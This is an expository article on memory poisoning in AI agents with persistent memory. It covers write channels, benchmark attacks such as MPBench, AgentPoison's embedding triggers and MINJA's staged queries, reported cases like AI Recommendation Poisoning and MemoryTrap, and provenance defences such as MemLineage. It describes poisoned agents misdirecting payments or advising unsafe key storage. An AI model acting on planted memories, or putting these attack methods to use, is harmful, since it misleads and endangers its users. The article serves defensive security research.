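# Provenance, audit and limits on learning for AI agents with memory

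## What agents keep from their interactions, and who can write to it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages or making payments. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers fix during training. While it works, it can also use a limited amount of text, called the context window, but that text is lost when the session ends. Without another way to store information, an agent would begin every task without any information about its user or its own earlier mistakes.

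Developers give agents persistent memory, which is text or data that an agent stores in one session and can read in a later one. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls it a default capability of deployed agents, and it seems to make them more useful. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

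Memory also lets outsiders influence an agent, because much of what agents store comes from web pages, emails and documents that nobody has checked. Security researchers call placing false or harmful content in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions "memory poisoning". How much damage a bad item can do depends a good deal on where it is stored.

### Four kinds of retained state

Researchers divide up agent memory in different ways. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort it partly by purpose, separating facts about users and the world from experience that improves problem-solving. *Learning to Remember* (2026) separates stores outside the model from knowledge in the weights, and adds a category for the traces, failures, workflows and code that agents keep to improve. It is easiest to work out who can corrupt each part of an agent's memory by separating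 notes and preferences, documents the agent retrieves from, procedures it saves, and changes to its weights.

Notes and preferences are short entries about a person or a task, such as a user's dislike of early flights. The agent usually writes them, either on request or unprompted, but anyone whose text the agent reads can influence what it writes. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists library files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the material ChatGPT's memory can draw on, so someone might be able to influence that memory by emailing the user. A note normally affects one user, or one team if the team shares a store.

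People can read and delete notes more easily than anything else an agent keeps, but they can delete less than they intended. ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, while the details it takes from past chats change over time. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not erase the memories that came from it. Switching off the memory feature does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user switches it back on.

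A document store is a collection, such as a company's manuals and contracts, that software searches for the agent. The software places the best-matching passages in the context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can edit the documents can write to this kind of memory, and if the collection takes in public web pages or customer uploads, almost anyone can. A false passage can reach every user whose question matches it until someone removes both the document and its entry in the search index. Staff can read the whole documents, but the model receives only fragments. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that cutting documents into chunks can separate a statement from the context that shows where it came from.

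Agents also save code, checklists and rules of thumb for reuse in a skill library. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) contrasts skills, which tell the agent how to act, with ordinary notes, most of which remain passive context that the agent has to reason about afresh each time. The agent writes skills from the record of its past tasks, so anyone who shaped those tasks has also influenced the skills. A skill applies to every later task the agent matches to it, and to other agents if they share the library. An engineer can read and delete a skill, but reading it may not reveal where it came from, and deleting a note leaves any skill already derived from it unchanged.

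Finally, developers can train the model further on users' ratings, edits, acceptances or conversations. Users supply the material, but only the developer runs the training. OpenAI reserves the right to use content, including memories, to improve its models for everyone unless the user opts out, and it excludes ChatGPT Team and Enterprise customers. One person's note could therefore contribute to a model that everyone shares. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes knowledge in weights as probability distributions rather than precise factual records, so there is no entry for an auditor to find and delete. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of the weights, but this loses everything else the model has learned since. Some developers keep a change in a small add-on called an adapter, which they can unload. This makes the change easier to reverse but doesn't make its contents more readable.

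Chen and colleagues trace how the same sentence, "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more," gains reach as it moves through several of these carriers. On a web page, it is a stranger's claim. Stored as a preference, it shapes one person's results, and as a workflow rule it can direct many later tasks. In the template for a tool's inputs, it can affect purchases and bookings. They use the term activation authority for a stored item's permission to influence a later decision, which they distinguish from permission to store the item at all. A company might reasonably let an agent save almost anything, as long as most of what it saves can never trigger a payment.

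### Writing, retrieving and acting

In a hypothetical case, a company's finance team uses an accounts assistant, an agent that checks invoices and prepares payments. An employee asks it to confirm a supplier's delivery terms. The assistant opens a web page that contains the terms and, further down, a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed, with a new account number. The assistant saves the note "Supplier has new bank details" with the number. Three weeks later, a different employee asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The software finds the note, and the assistant prepares a payment to the new account.

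Louck describes this cycle as write, retrieve, act. Hu and colleagues break it down further, and their notation is useful because it shows exactly what the model receives. They write M for the contents of memory at a given moment. A formation step turns raw material, such as tool outputs and the agent's own reasoning, into candidate entries. An evolution step then fits the candidates into the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what looks useless. At retrieval, the system computes

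m = R(M, o, Q)

where o is what the agent currently observes, Q is the task, and m is the selection of memory that goes into the context window. The agent then chooses its action a by its policy π:

a = π(o, m, Q)

In the accounts example, the damage starts at the writing stage. Formation selects and rewords information, so the note may keep the account number but lose the web address. If the store already holds the supplier's real number, the evolution step must resolve the conflict, and a system that prefers newer entries will discard the correct one.

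Retrieval makes things worse for reasons unrelated to malice. Most systems choose stored items by similarity to the current request, and a note about a supplier's bank details closely matches a request to pay that supplier. Similarity measures relevance, regardless of who wrote the text, and Chen and colleagues note that a ranking step can move a low-authority source to the front because it fits the query. When the agent acts, the formula includes both m and Q, the employee's actual request, but doesn't mark m as a stranger's claim or Q as an order from someone entitled to give it.

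### Why a model cannot reliably separate facts from instructions

The model has no built-in way to treat retrieved text as information and only the user's words as commands. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where he compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

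A language model has no such separation. The developer's rules, the user's request, the retrieved notes and the web page reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it predicts the next token from everything before it. An attacker who can get text into that sequence can try to steer the prediction, which is called prompt injection. Security specialists call it indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and the text arrives in material the system processes. David C describes a recruitment system in which a candidate hides in a CV an instruction to approve the application, and the model follows it.

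Developers can tag outside text as data and train models to prioritise genuine instructions. David C sees both measures as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. He thinks they make a successful attack less likely, but doubts that anything will eliminate the problem the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. A model that resisted nearly every attack would not refute him, because his doubt is about whether protection can be guaranteed. He would prefer that designers use ordinary code outside the model to limit what the system can do.

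Even a model that perfectly separates data from instructions could still pay the wrong account. The web page that the accounts assistant read contained no command. It stated that "the supplier's bank details have changed", and the assistant treated this as fact.

Persistence makes injected instructions more dangerous. An instruction that exists only in the context window has to take effect before the session ends. The agent may still do something irreversible in that time, which is why Chen and colleagues warn against weaker checks on short-lived text. Once the agent has written the instruction to memory, though, the attacker no longer needs to get the timing right. The note can stay unused until a relevant request arrives, then affect later requests too, each from a different employee. By then the web page is no longer in the context window, and anyone who checks the assistant's reasons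 will find an unremarkable note in the assistant's own words. Louck adds that a poisoned memory is benign until it activates, so a filter that checks memories as they are written has little to catch.

### Integrity and the flow of information

Computer security separates confidentiality, which is about who may see information, from integrity, which is about protecting it from improper change. Memory poisoning is an integrity problem. Kenneth Biba set out the theory for such problems in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He counted supplying false data among the ways one part of a system can sabotage another.

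Biba gives every program (a "subject", s) and every piece of stored data (an "object", o) an integrity level, il. His strict policy has two main rules:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

A program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or change anything more trustworthy than itself. Biba proves that under these rules, if information travels along any chain of reads and writes, the object at the end has an integrity level no higher than the object at the start. Low-integrity input therefore cannot reach high-integrity data.

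Taken literally, the strict policy would forbid a trusted accounts assistant from opening a web page at all. Biba's low-water mark policy is more permissive. It lets the program read what it likes and lowers the program's level to match:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

After reading the page, the assistant would drop to the level of the open web and could no longer change supplier records. A very similar rule has resurfaced for language models. David C recommends a formula, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that lowers a model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing.

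Biba found the low-water mark rule disagreeable in practice, because a program that reads low-trust data can lock itself out of its own work and can recover only by restarting. If an assistant has persistent memory, restarting can defeat the rule, because a new session restores the assistant to full trust while the note it wrote in the old session remains. The rule holds only if the note keeps its low trust level, so that reading it lowers the assistant's trust level again.

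What level should the note have, given that it came partly from an employee's request and partly from a web page? Dorothy Denning supplied the general answer a year before Biba's report. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives each item a security class and writes A → B when information in class A may flow into class B. An operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything made by combining two inputs. If a program computes a value from items with classes a₁ to aₙ and stores it in an object of class b, the system is secure only if

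a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ → b

The classes form a lattice, so any two of them have a well-defined combination. Denning was thinking about secrecy, where combining secret and public material gives a secret result. For integrity the order is reversed, so combining trusted and untrusted material gives an untrusted result. The assistant's note is untrusted, and it remains so however well the assistant rewrites it.

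Denning also saw that information can flow without anyone copying it. When a program sets b to zero only if a is zero, an observer may learn something about a by looking at b, even on a run where the program never touched b. She called this implicit flow, and it is common in agents. If the web page persuades the assistant to mark a supplier as verified, the page has affected the record even though none of its text was copied there. Any text in the context window might affect any output in this way, so a cautious tracker has to label each output as influenced by all of that text. Biba observed that under a version of his policy that lowers the level of data as well as programs, careless behaviour would bring everything in the system down to the lowest level present. Anyone who applies these ideas to agents has to keep the labels accurate without ending up with a store in which everything is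 untrusted.

Louck builds on both ideas for agent memory. In his scheme, a monitor outside the model labels each item with its origin when the agent writes it. The monitor bases the label on the channel through which the content arrived: the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing or untrusted outside material. It ignores the wording because an attacker can write anything.

### A trusted source can be wrong

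None of these mechanisms establishes whether the supplier has changed banks. A web page with a low label may be accurate, and the finance team's supplier database, which has a high label, may contain a typing error or an outdated number. Under MITRE's definition, a system has integrity if it adheres to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is any good. Biba assumes that someone outside the system has already checked that it works properly, and aims to keep it that way.

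Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, make a related distinction between what influenced an action and what supports it. They write that a false memory item "can cause an action while supporting nothing." A complete record of the accounts assistant's run would show that the note led to the payment, but it would give the company no reason to believe the account number. To check the number, someone has to ask the supplier through a contact the company already knows, or compare the number with sources that did not all copy it from the same place.

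An agent with memory therefore needs provenance for its stored items, which is a record of where each one came from and what has happened to it since. Without that record, nobody can tell the assistant's note from one that the finance director dictated. The company also has to audit the stores it trusts, because an honest mistake is stored with a valid provenance record, and so is anything that arrives through a compromised tool. Developers also need to limit what an agent may learn from interaction. Suppose the accounts assistant turns its experience into a skill that looks up the supplier's current bank details online before every payment. The bad note concerned one supplier, but the skill puts payments to every supplier at risk, and deleting the note will not remove the skill. If the developer then trains the model on records of payments that employees approved, there may be no single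 entry to delete.

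## How untrusted content enters an agent's memory

The accounts assistant saved a stranger's account number without being told to, because it judged the number worth keeping. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, which also introduced a set of memory-poisoning tests called MPBench, describes this as one of four ways into an agent's memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who cannot read or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user and does not know which model the agent runs on. The attacker can only put text where the agent will read it, for example on a web page, in an email or in a tool's output.

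### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues define each channel by what triggers the write to memory and what determines its content. In an explicit write, an instruction to remember something triggers the write, and the agent stores what the instruction specifies without evaluating it. Users save preferences this way, but outsiders can also write to the agent's memory by placing such an instruction on a web page.

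Agents also save things without being asked, under a standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's background instructions). The policy might be to keep anything relevant, and the model decides what is relevant. The note about the supplier's bank details entered memory this way.

Content also enters memory through compaction, when an agent summarises a conversation that has reached a length limit or ended and saves the summary. What is kept depends on the summarising model. Lastly, an agent can turn a finished task into a reusable skill because it notices that the steps were new or successful.

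Only the explicit channel depends on text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model infers what to keep, so a plain false statement can be enough to get into memory. *MemPoison* (2026), a second benchmark, sorts the routes by where the text came from (the user, a tool or another agent). MPBench's seven task domains cover files, web browsing, email, calendars, Slack, running code and using skills, but not messages from other agents.

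### Nine weaknesses behind the channels

Dash and colleagues trace the channels to nine weaknesses, two of which are in the model. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and when several sources share the context window, it cannot reliably tell which one a statement came from.

The prompts that developers write can also let untrusted content into memory. Policies on what to save tend to be vague, so harmful text can fit them. Compaction prompts usually don't ask the model to treat trusted and untrusted material differently, so a stranger's claim can end up in the same summary as the user's own words.

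The other five come from how developers build the system around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to store it and the storing.
- The user's words, tool outputs and old memories all sit in one shared context.
- Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, because the length of their text counts towards the limit.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
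- Some agents revise their own skills and treat every run without an error as confirmation, which can entrench a harmful step.

The nine vulnerabilities are related, and they do not each need a separate fix. Dash and colleagues say that the missing check on skills has the same structure as the missing check on other entries. The shared context matters mainly because the model cannot keep track of sources within it. Checking content when it is written to memory would help with several of the nine.

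### Six attack classes and how often they worked

MPBench covers six classes of attack. Two use commands, one that tells the agent outright to remember something and one that takes effect only when the user gives a common affirmative reply. A third repeats a claim across the material so that the summarising model treats it as important. A fourth presents a false fact that fits the agent's saving policy, a fifth presents a made-up record of a past success, and the last sets a task designed to leave a harmful step in a saved skill.

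Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, the agent did a task that exposed it to the attacker's text. A second model then checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's directive. In a later session, the agent received a related request, and the researchers checked whether its response followed the planted entry.

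Their "attack success rate" is the share of attempts that succeeded in writing to the agent's memory, and their second rate is the share of those successful writes that later changed the agent's behaviour. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that changed the agent's behaviour, shown here as "stored and followed".

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and followed |
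|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False record of past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a skill | does not apply | does not apply | 58.3% | 36.0% |

On average, about 5% of attacks changed what OpenClaw did later, against about 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference has to come from the software around it. HERMES saves more readily and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. How the agents read memory seems to matter more than how they save it. HERMES stored about twice as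 many attacks as OpenClaw, but was nearly four times as likely to follow an attack once it was stored.

False-fact attacks had a low success rate on OpenClaw, but that offers little reassurance because they succeeded far more often on HERMES and are hard to filter. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors, and the best one caught 84% of the attacks with telltale wording and 42.5% of those without it.

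These numbers could be too high or too low for real agents. For email, Slack and web browsing, the attacker's text arrived in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A real agent may get no such warning, which would make the attack easier. But the attack would also depend on the agent coming across the text and its user later asking a related question. Only one model was tested, so the exact percentages probably won't apply to other agents.

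### From write access to ordinary queries

Other researchers have reported higher rates, often by giving the attacker more access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its attacker can already add entries to the store and examine the software that computes similarity. The attack also requires a chosen phrase, the trigger, to appear in the victim's request.

Retrieval software commonly turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The AgentPoison method searches for a trigger that moves any request containing it into a tight cluster, away from ordinary requests. The poisoned entries contain the same trigger and lie in the same cluster, so the software retrieves them when a request contains the trigger but not otherwise.

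The researchers planted 20 poisoned entries among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 among a health-record agent's 700 experiences. The paper's abstract claims an attack success rate above 80%, but that matches the share of tests in which the software retrieved only poisoned entries, which was 81.2%. The attacker's intended effect, such as a collision, followed in 62.6%. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract also puts the poisoned share of the store below 0.1%, but for the health-record agent it was about 0.3%.

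AgentPoison showed that very few entries can be enough, but it left open how an outsider would plant them or get the trigger into another user's request. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that drops both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends ordinary queries.

MINJA exploits agents that save past queries, along with their own reasoning, as examples for later. The attacker asks about one patient and gives a false reason to consult another patient's record. The agent follows that reason to the wrong record and stores its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the query, including less of the false reason each time, and the stored examples still lead the agent to the wrong record. Eventually the agent stores a normal-looking question with corrupted reasoning, which it is likely to retrieve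 when a real user asks something similar.

Dong and colleagues tested health-record, shopping and question-answering agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents produced the corrupted reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries, and 76.8% of victims' queries then led to the attacker's result. Success ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 98.9% for one shopping agent.

The result depends on users sharing a memory store. Hospital staff might well share one, but consumer assistants generally keep a separate memory for each person. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of sharing. This seems to be a mistake, because the setting lets OpenAI train on users' content and does not place one user's memories in another's context window. If stores are separate, the attacker would first need something like a hijacked account, as Dong and colleagues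 acknowledge.

### Memories that stay dormant

Keeping a memory store private doesn't protect it from malicious content that the user brings in. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a document, web page or code repository that the user asks an assistant to read. Text in that source causes the assistant to save a fabricated memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a rule about where to upload files. The attacker does nothing further, and the memory has no effect until a request makes it relevant, perhaps several conversations later.

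The researchers used one model to propose wordings for the attack and another to criticise the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents. They tested it on six models from early 2026, with 500 false memories about conversation and preferences and 200 designed to change how an agent acts. When the assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about conversation and preferences and 91.5% of those designed to change its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. A simpler attack from earlier work succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.5, so the high figures apply to an attacker who has prepared extensively.

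Most models readily stored the planted memory, but its later effect depended on what the user asked for. In the main retrieval test, related requests retrieved the memory 90–98% of the time and unrelated requests 3–18%. The paper's abstract reports that planted memories caused the intended agent actions in 60–89% of cases, but this counts only cases in which the memory had already reached the model. When storage and retrieval were included, and a separate memory manager chose what to retrieve, the attack succeeded on 3–66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and on at most 5% of unrelated ones.

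As in MPBench, the software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which differ in how they present documents and describe the memory tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most of the action-related memories in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its training also helped.

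Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. The attacks were chosen because they had already succeeded in testing, so the trial confirms that the weakness exists in real products but does not measure how often a new attack would work.

An attacker can plant a false memory in an agent with a single email. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that one such attack, called MEMGHOST, worked 49% of the time even on a model trained to ignore outside instructions.

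Attacks that lie dormant are also harder to test for. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes examining 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks with a colleague at the University of Calgary. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour gradually or only after a trigger, and tests of one step at a time could miss them until the effects appeared.

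### How well the results survive realistic conditions

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's published success rates come from idealised conditions, particularly memory stores with little legitimate content. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent whose memory was shared among hospital staff, using 50 variants of the false explanation to redirect queries from one patient's record to another's. In one experiment, six stored records were enough to greatly reduce the attack's success rate.

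With an empty store, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the store already held six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

The attack failed in different ways on the two models. On GPT-4o-mini, correct records mostly displaced the poisoned ones in the retrieved selection. On Llama, the measured injection rate stayed near 100%, and Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the correct examples instead. The poisoned records remained in the store in both cases, and increasing the number of records retrieved per query from three to ten brought the attack's success rate back up to 38% and 27%.

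The experiment described as realistic was small, with only six records, one pair of patients and one test question. The agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, whereas Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings. This difference could matter a lot for queries that differ by little more than a patient number. Sunil and colleagues expect the millions of records in a real hospital system to make the attack even harder, but they didn't test this.

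In the original MINJA paper, Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries mixed in with the attack from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital database, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other, and it barely changed for the shopping agent. Dong and colleagues suspect the drop was larger on the first database because its queries are so short and alike that other patients' records displace the poisoned ones. Even with 100 ordinary queries, they sent 15 attack queries for each target, a far larger share than an attacker could expect in a busy system.

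These ordinary queries were unrelated to the victim, whereas Sunil and colleagues added correct records about the victim. That probably explains much of the difference. A large store seems to protect a patient when it holds accurate records about that patient, which compete with the false one for space in the context window. There are no such records for a new patient, or for a supplier the accounts assistant has never dealt with.

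So the objection holds against MINJA's average of 76.8%, which should not be taken as the risk to an established system. It has less force against *Hidden in Memory*, where the fabricated entry is often a preference or rule on which the user has never expressed a view, so there may be no correct memory to compete with it. Pulipaka and colleagues also placed the false memories among harmless ones before testing retrieval, and related requests still retrieved them.

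### What has happened outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had found over 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose in 60 days of AI-related web addresses from email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, which had put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source.

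The companies were all real businesses, including health and finance firms and one security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools marketed as a way to get websites cited by AI systems. It calls the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning and compares it with older tricks for manipulating search results.

Microsoft observed attempts but does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot. The post's story of an executive who signs a multi-year contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

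The method can also produce wrong origin labels, because the instruction reaches the assistant as the user's own prompt. A monitor that assigns trust by channel, as Louck proposes, would give the instruction the user's level of trust unless it recorded that the text came from a link.

In the best-documented case involving a coding agent, Cisco researchers compromised the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the security organisation OWASP and written by a co-lead of its guidance on memory poisoning, calls the vulnerability MemoryTrap. The user asks the agent to set up an untrusted code repository and approves the installation of its software packages. A script in a package then rewrites the agent's memory files for every project and changes settings so that the rewritten memory persists after a restart.

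In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as authoritative. The poisoned agent advised the researchers to store a secret access key in shared source code, and gave no warning. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. Cisco's Idan Habler said in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that one poisoned entry could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts). Cisco describes a proof of concept and reports no use by attackers.

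People can reasonably disagree about whether MemoryTrap is a flaw in the agent's memory. A script wrote to the memory files directly, without the model choosing to save anything, and MPBench excludes attackers with that kind of access. Anthropic says Claude Code fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. A malicious script with those permissions could do a lot of other damage. But Anthropic's change addressed a real problem, because ordinary text files had the same authority as the system prompt.

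Security firms continue to issue warnings based on demonstrations. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes one from Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page leads a travel assistant to store a fake booking provider and recommend it later.

Microsoft, Cisco and Forcepoint document no case in which a criminal planted a memory and a victim lost money, but such cases would be hard to spot. Microsoft found its 50 prompts because the companies had written them into web addresses that its scanners could read. Hidden text on a web page leaves no such trace in email traffic, and if it takes effect weeks later, the victim may have little reason to connect the loss with the page.

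## Recording the source of each stored item

With a provenance record, the accounts assistant's note about the supplier's bank details would have kept its source's web address and a low trust level. That would have given the employee paying the invoice a reason to check the account number, and ordinary software could have held the payment until someone did.

### What to record, and who should record it

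Wang and colleagues want every memory entry to record its type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the evidence behind it, how the agent transformed that evidence, a confidence level and a history of updates. They also want the store to separate raw observations from facts that the agent extracted, inferred or later revised. "This page lists a new account number" is an observation, but the assistant turned it into "Supplier has new bank details" and stored only that version.

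A source record written by the model itself would be unreliable. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the surrounding software logs as they happen, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. An attacker might also manipulate the record, because the model reads the attacker's text while it writes. A page that can get the model to save a false account number might also get it to name the finance director as the source. The software that fetched the page can record the address it fetched, regardless of the page's text.

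Some designs hide most of the record from the model. In *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents that share memory, the model receives a note's text and at most a few details of its origin. The full history and the risk labels stay with the guard software.

The MemLineage system (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps one of the most detailed records, attaching the fields below to every entry. The right-hand column shows what each field would contain for the accounts assistant's note, assuming that the software also made records of the web page and the employee's request.

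| Field | What it holds | The assistant's note |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique label for the entry | A new label |
| Content | The stored text | "Supplier has new bank details", with the account number |
| Writer | The user, agent, tool or outside party that wrote the entry | The accounts assistant |
| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data | The fingerprint of the web page |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the context window at the time of writing | The fingerprint of the developer's instructions, the request and the page together |
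| Trust level | 0 (trusted), 1 (derived from trusted items), 2 (derived from untrusted items) or 3 (external) | 3 |
| Parents | The earlier entries that may have influenced this one | The web page and the employee's request |
| Weights | The estimated influence of each parent, from 0 to 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Time | When the software wrote the entry | The moment of saving |
| Nonce | A random value that makes the record unique | A new random value |
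| Signature | A code that protects all the other fields | Made with the assistant's key |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a different string, but nobody can recover the data from the string. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the page along with the source hash. If the website has changed since, the hash will show that today's page is different, but not what the old page contained.

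*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a record that also links each entry to the user's original intent, the step in the agent's plan, the tool call that produced the content and the permission that allowed the write. This could help a great deal in the accounts case, where the employee asked only about delivery terms, so a bank account number saved during that task should look out of place. If the company later learned that a session had been compromised, it could also quarantine everything the agent wrote during that session.

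### What a signature establishes

Each writer in MemLineage keeps a private key secret, and the software holds the matching public key in a registry. The writer uses the private key to compute a signature from every other field in the record, and the software uses the public key to check the signature. If someone changed the account number, or lowered the trust level from 3 to 0, the check would fail and the software would drop the note before the model saw it.

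A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The registry of keys needs protection too, because an attacker who could attach the assistant's name to a new key could sign notes as the assistant. Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage rejects any attempt to register the same writer twice and requires a separate command to change a key.

Signatures would have made the MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code harder, because a script that rewrites memory files cannot produce valid signatures without a key. But Ouyang and Hou assume that attackers cannot read private keys or alter the program that runs the agent. A script with all the user's permissions might be able to do both, depending on where the keys are stored.

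Signatures don't protect against the assistant's own mistake. The assistant wrote the note and nobody altered it, so the signature is valid, but it doesn't show that the account number is correct or that the number came from a web page. The list of parents is supposed to record where the number came from, but signing the list only protects it from later changes. As Wang and colleagues point out, a record with strong protection against tampering can still contain a wrong link.

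### Lineage as a graph

Lineage is the part of provenance that records which earlier items a new item was made from. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing data from agent memory, divides a store into source objects, such as user messages and tool results, and derived objects, which the agent wrote from other objects. Arrows from each object to the objects made from it form a graph with no loops, because an object can only be made from earlier ones.

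In the paper's example, Alice tells an agent her new door code on Monday. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate note that Alice has a new door code. On Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The links from Alice's message lead to the summary, the note and the profile, so anyone removing the code has to check those three objects and the message itself. A search for only the objects made directly from the message would miss the profile.

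Software cannot easily draw these arrows. Security tools have long tracked untrusted data through ordinary programs by following values from one memory location to another. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this method fails with language models because they paraphrase, summarise and translate, so the assistant's note might share no phrase with the web page. The software can log what was in the context window when the model wrote the note, but it has to estimate which parts influenced the note.

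### How MemLineage passes on distrust

MemLineage gives each arrow from a parent p to a new item c a weight, w(p, c), and compares it with a threshold, τ. It then calculates the new item's trust level:

trust(c) = max over all parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Higher numbers mean less trust, so the new item takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight is above the threshold. For the assistant's note, the web page contributes 1 × 3 and the employee's request contributes 1 × 0. The maximum is 3, so the note is as untrusted as the page.

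If the assistant later copies the note into a supplier profile, the same calculation also gives the profile a 3. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches the end of a chain of any length if every link exceeds the threshold. The proof is by induction. If the label has reached one item and the next link exceeds the threshold, the next item gets the label too.

If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the rule gives the new item a 0, the most trusted level. This default is dangerous because underestimating a weight can make a stranger's claim fully trusted. Ouyang and Hou call the default conservative because it doesn't assign an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they acknowledge that it is also the most permissive choice for a system deciding whether to allow a payment. Developers can reverse the default if they accept more false alarms.

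The result depends on the weights, which MemLineage can estimate in three ways. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent retrieved or received from a tool just before writing. This cannot underestimate the weight of a parent that the software has recorded. But it will mark a note as untrusted because of an unrelated web page, which is the problem Biba found with lowering trust levels automatically.

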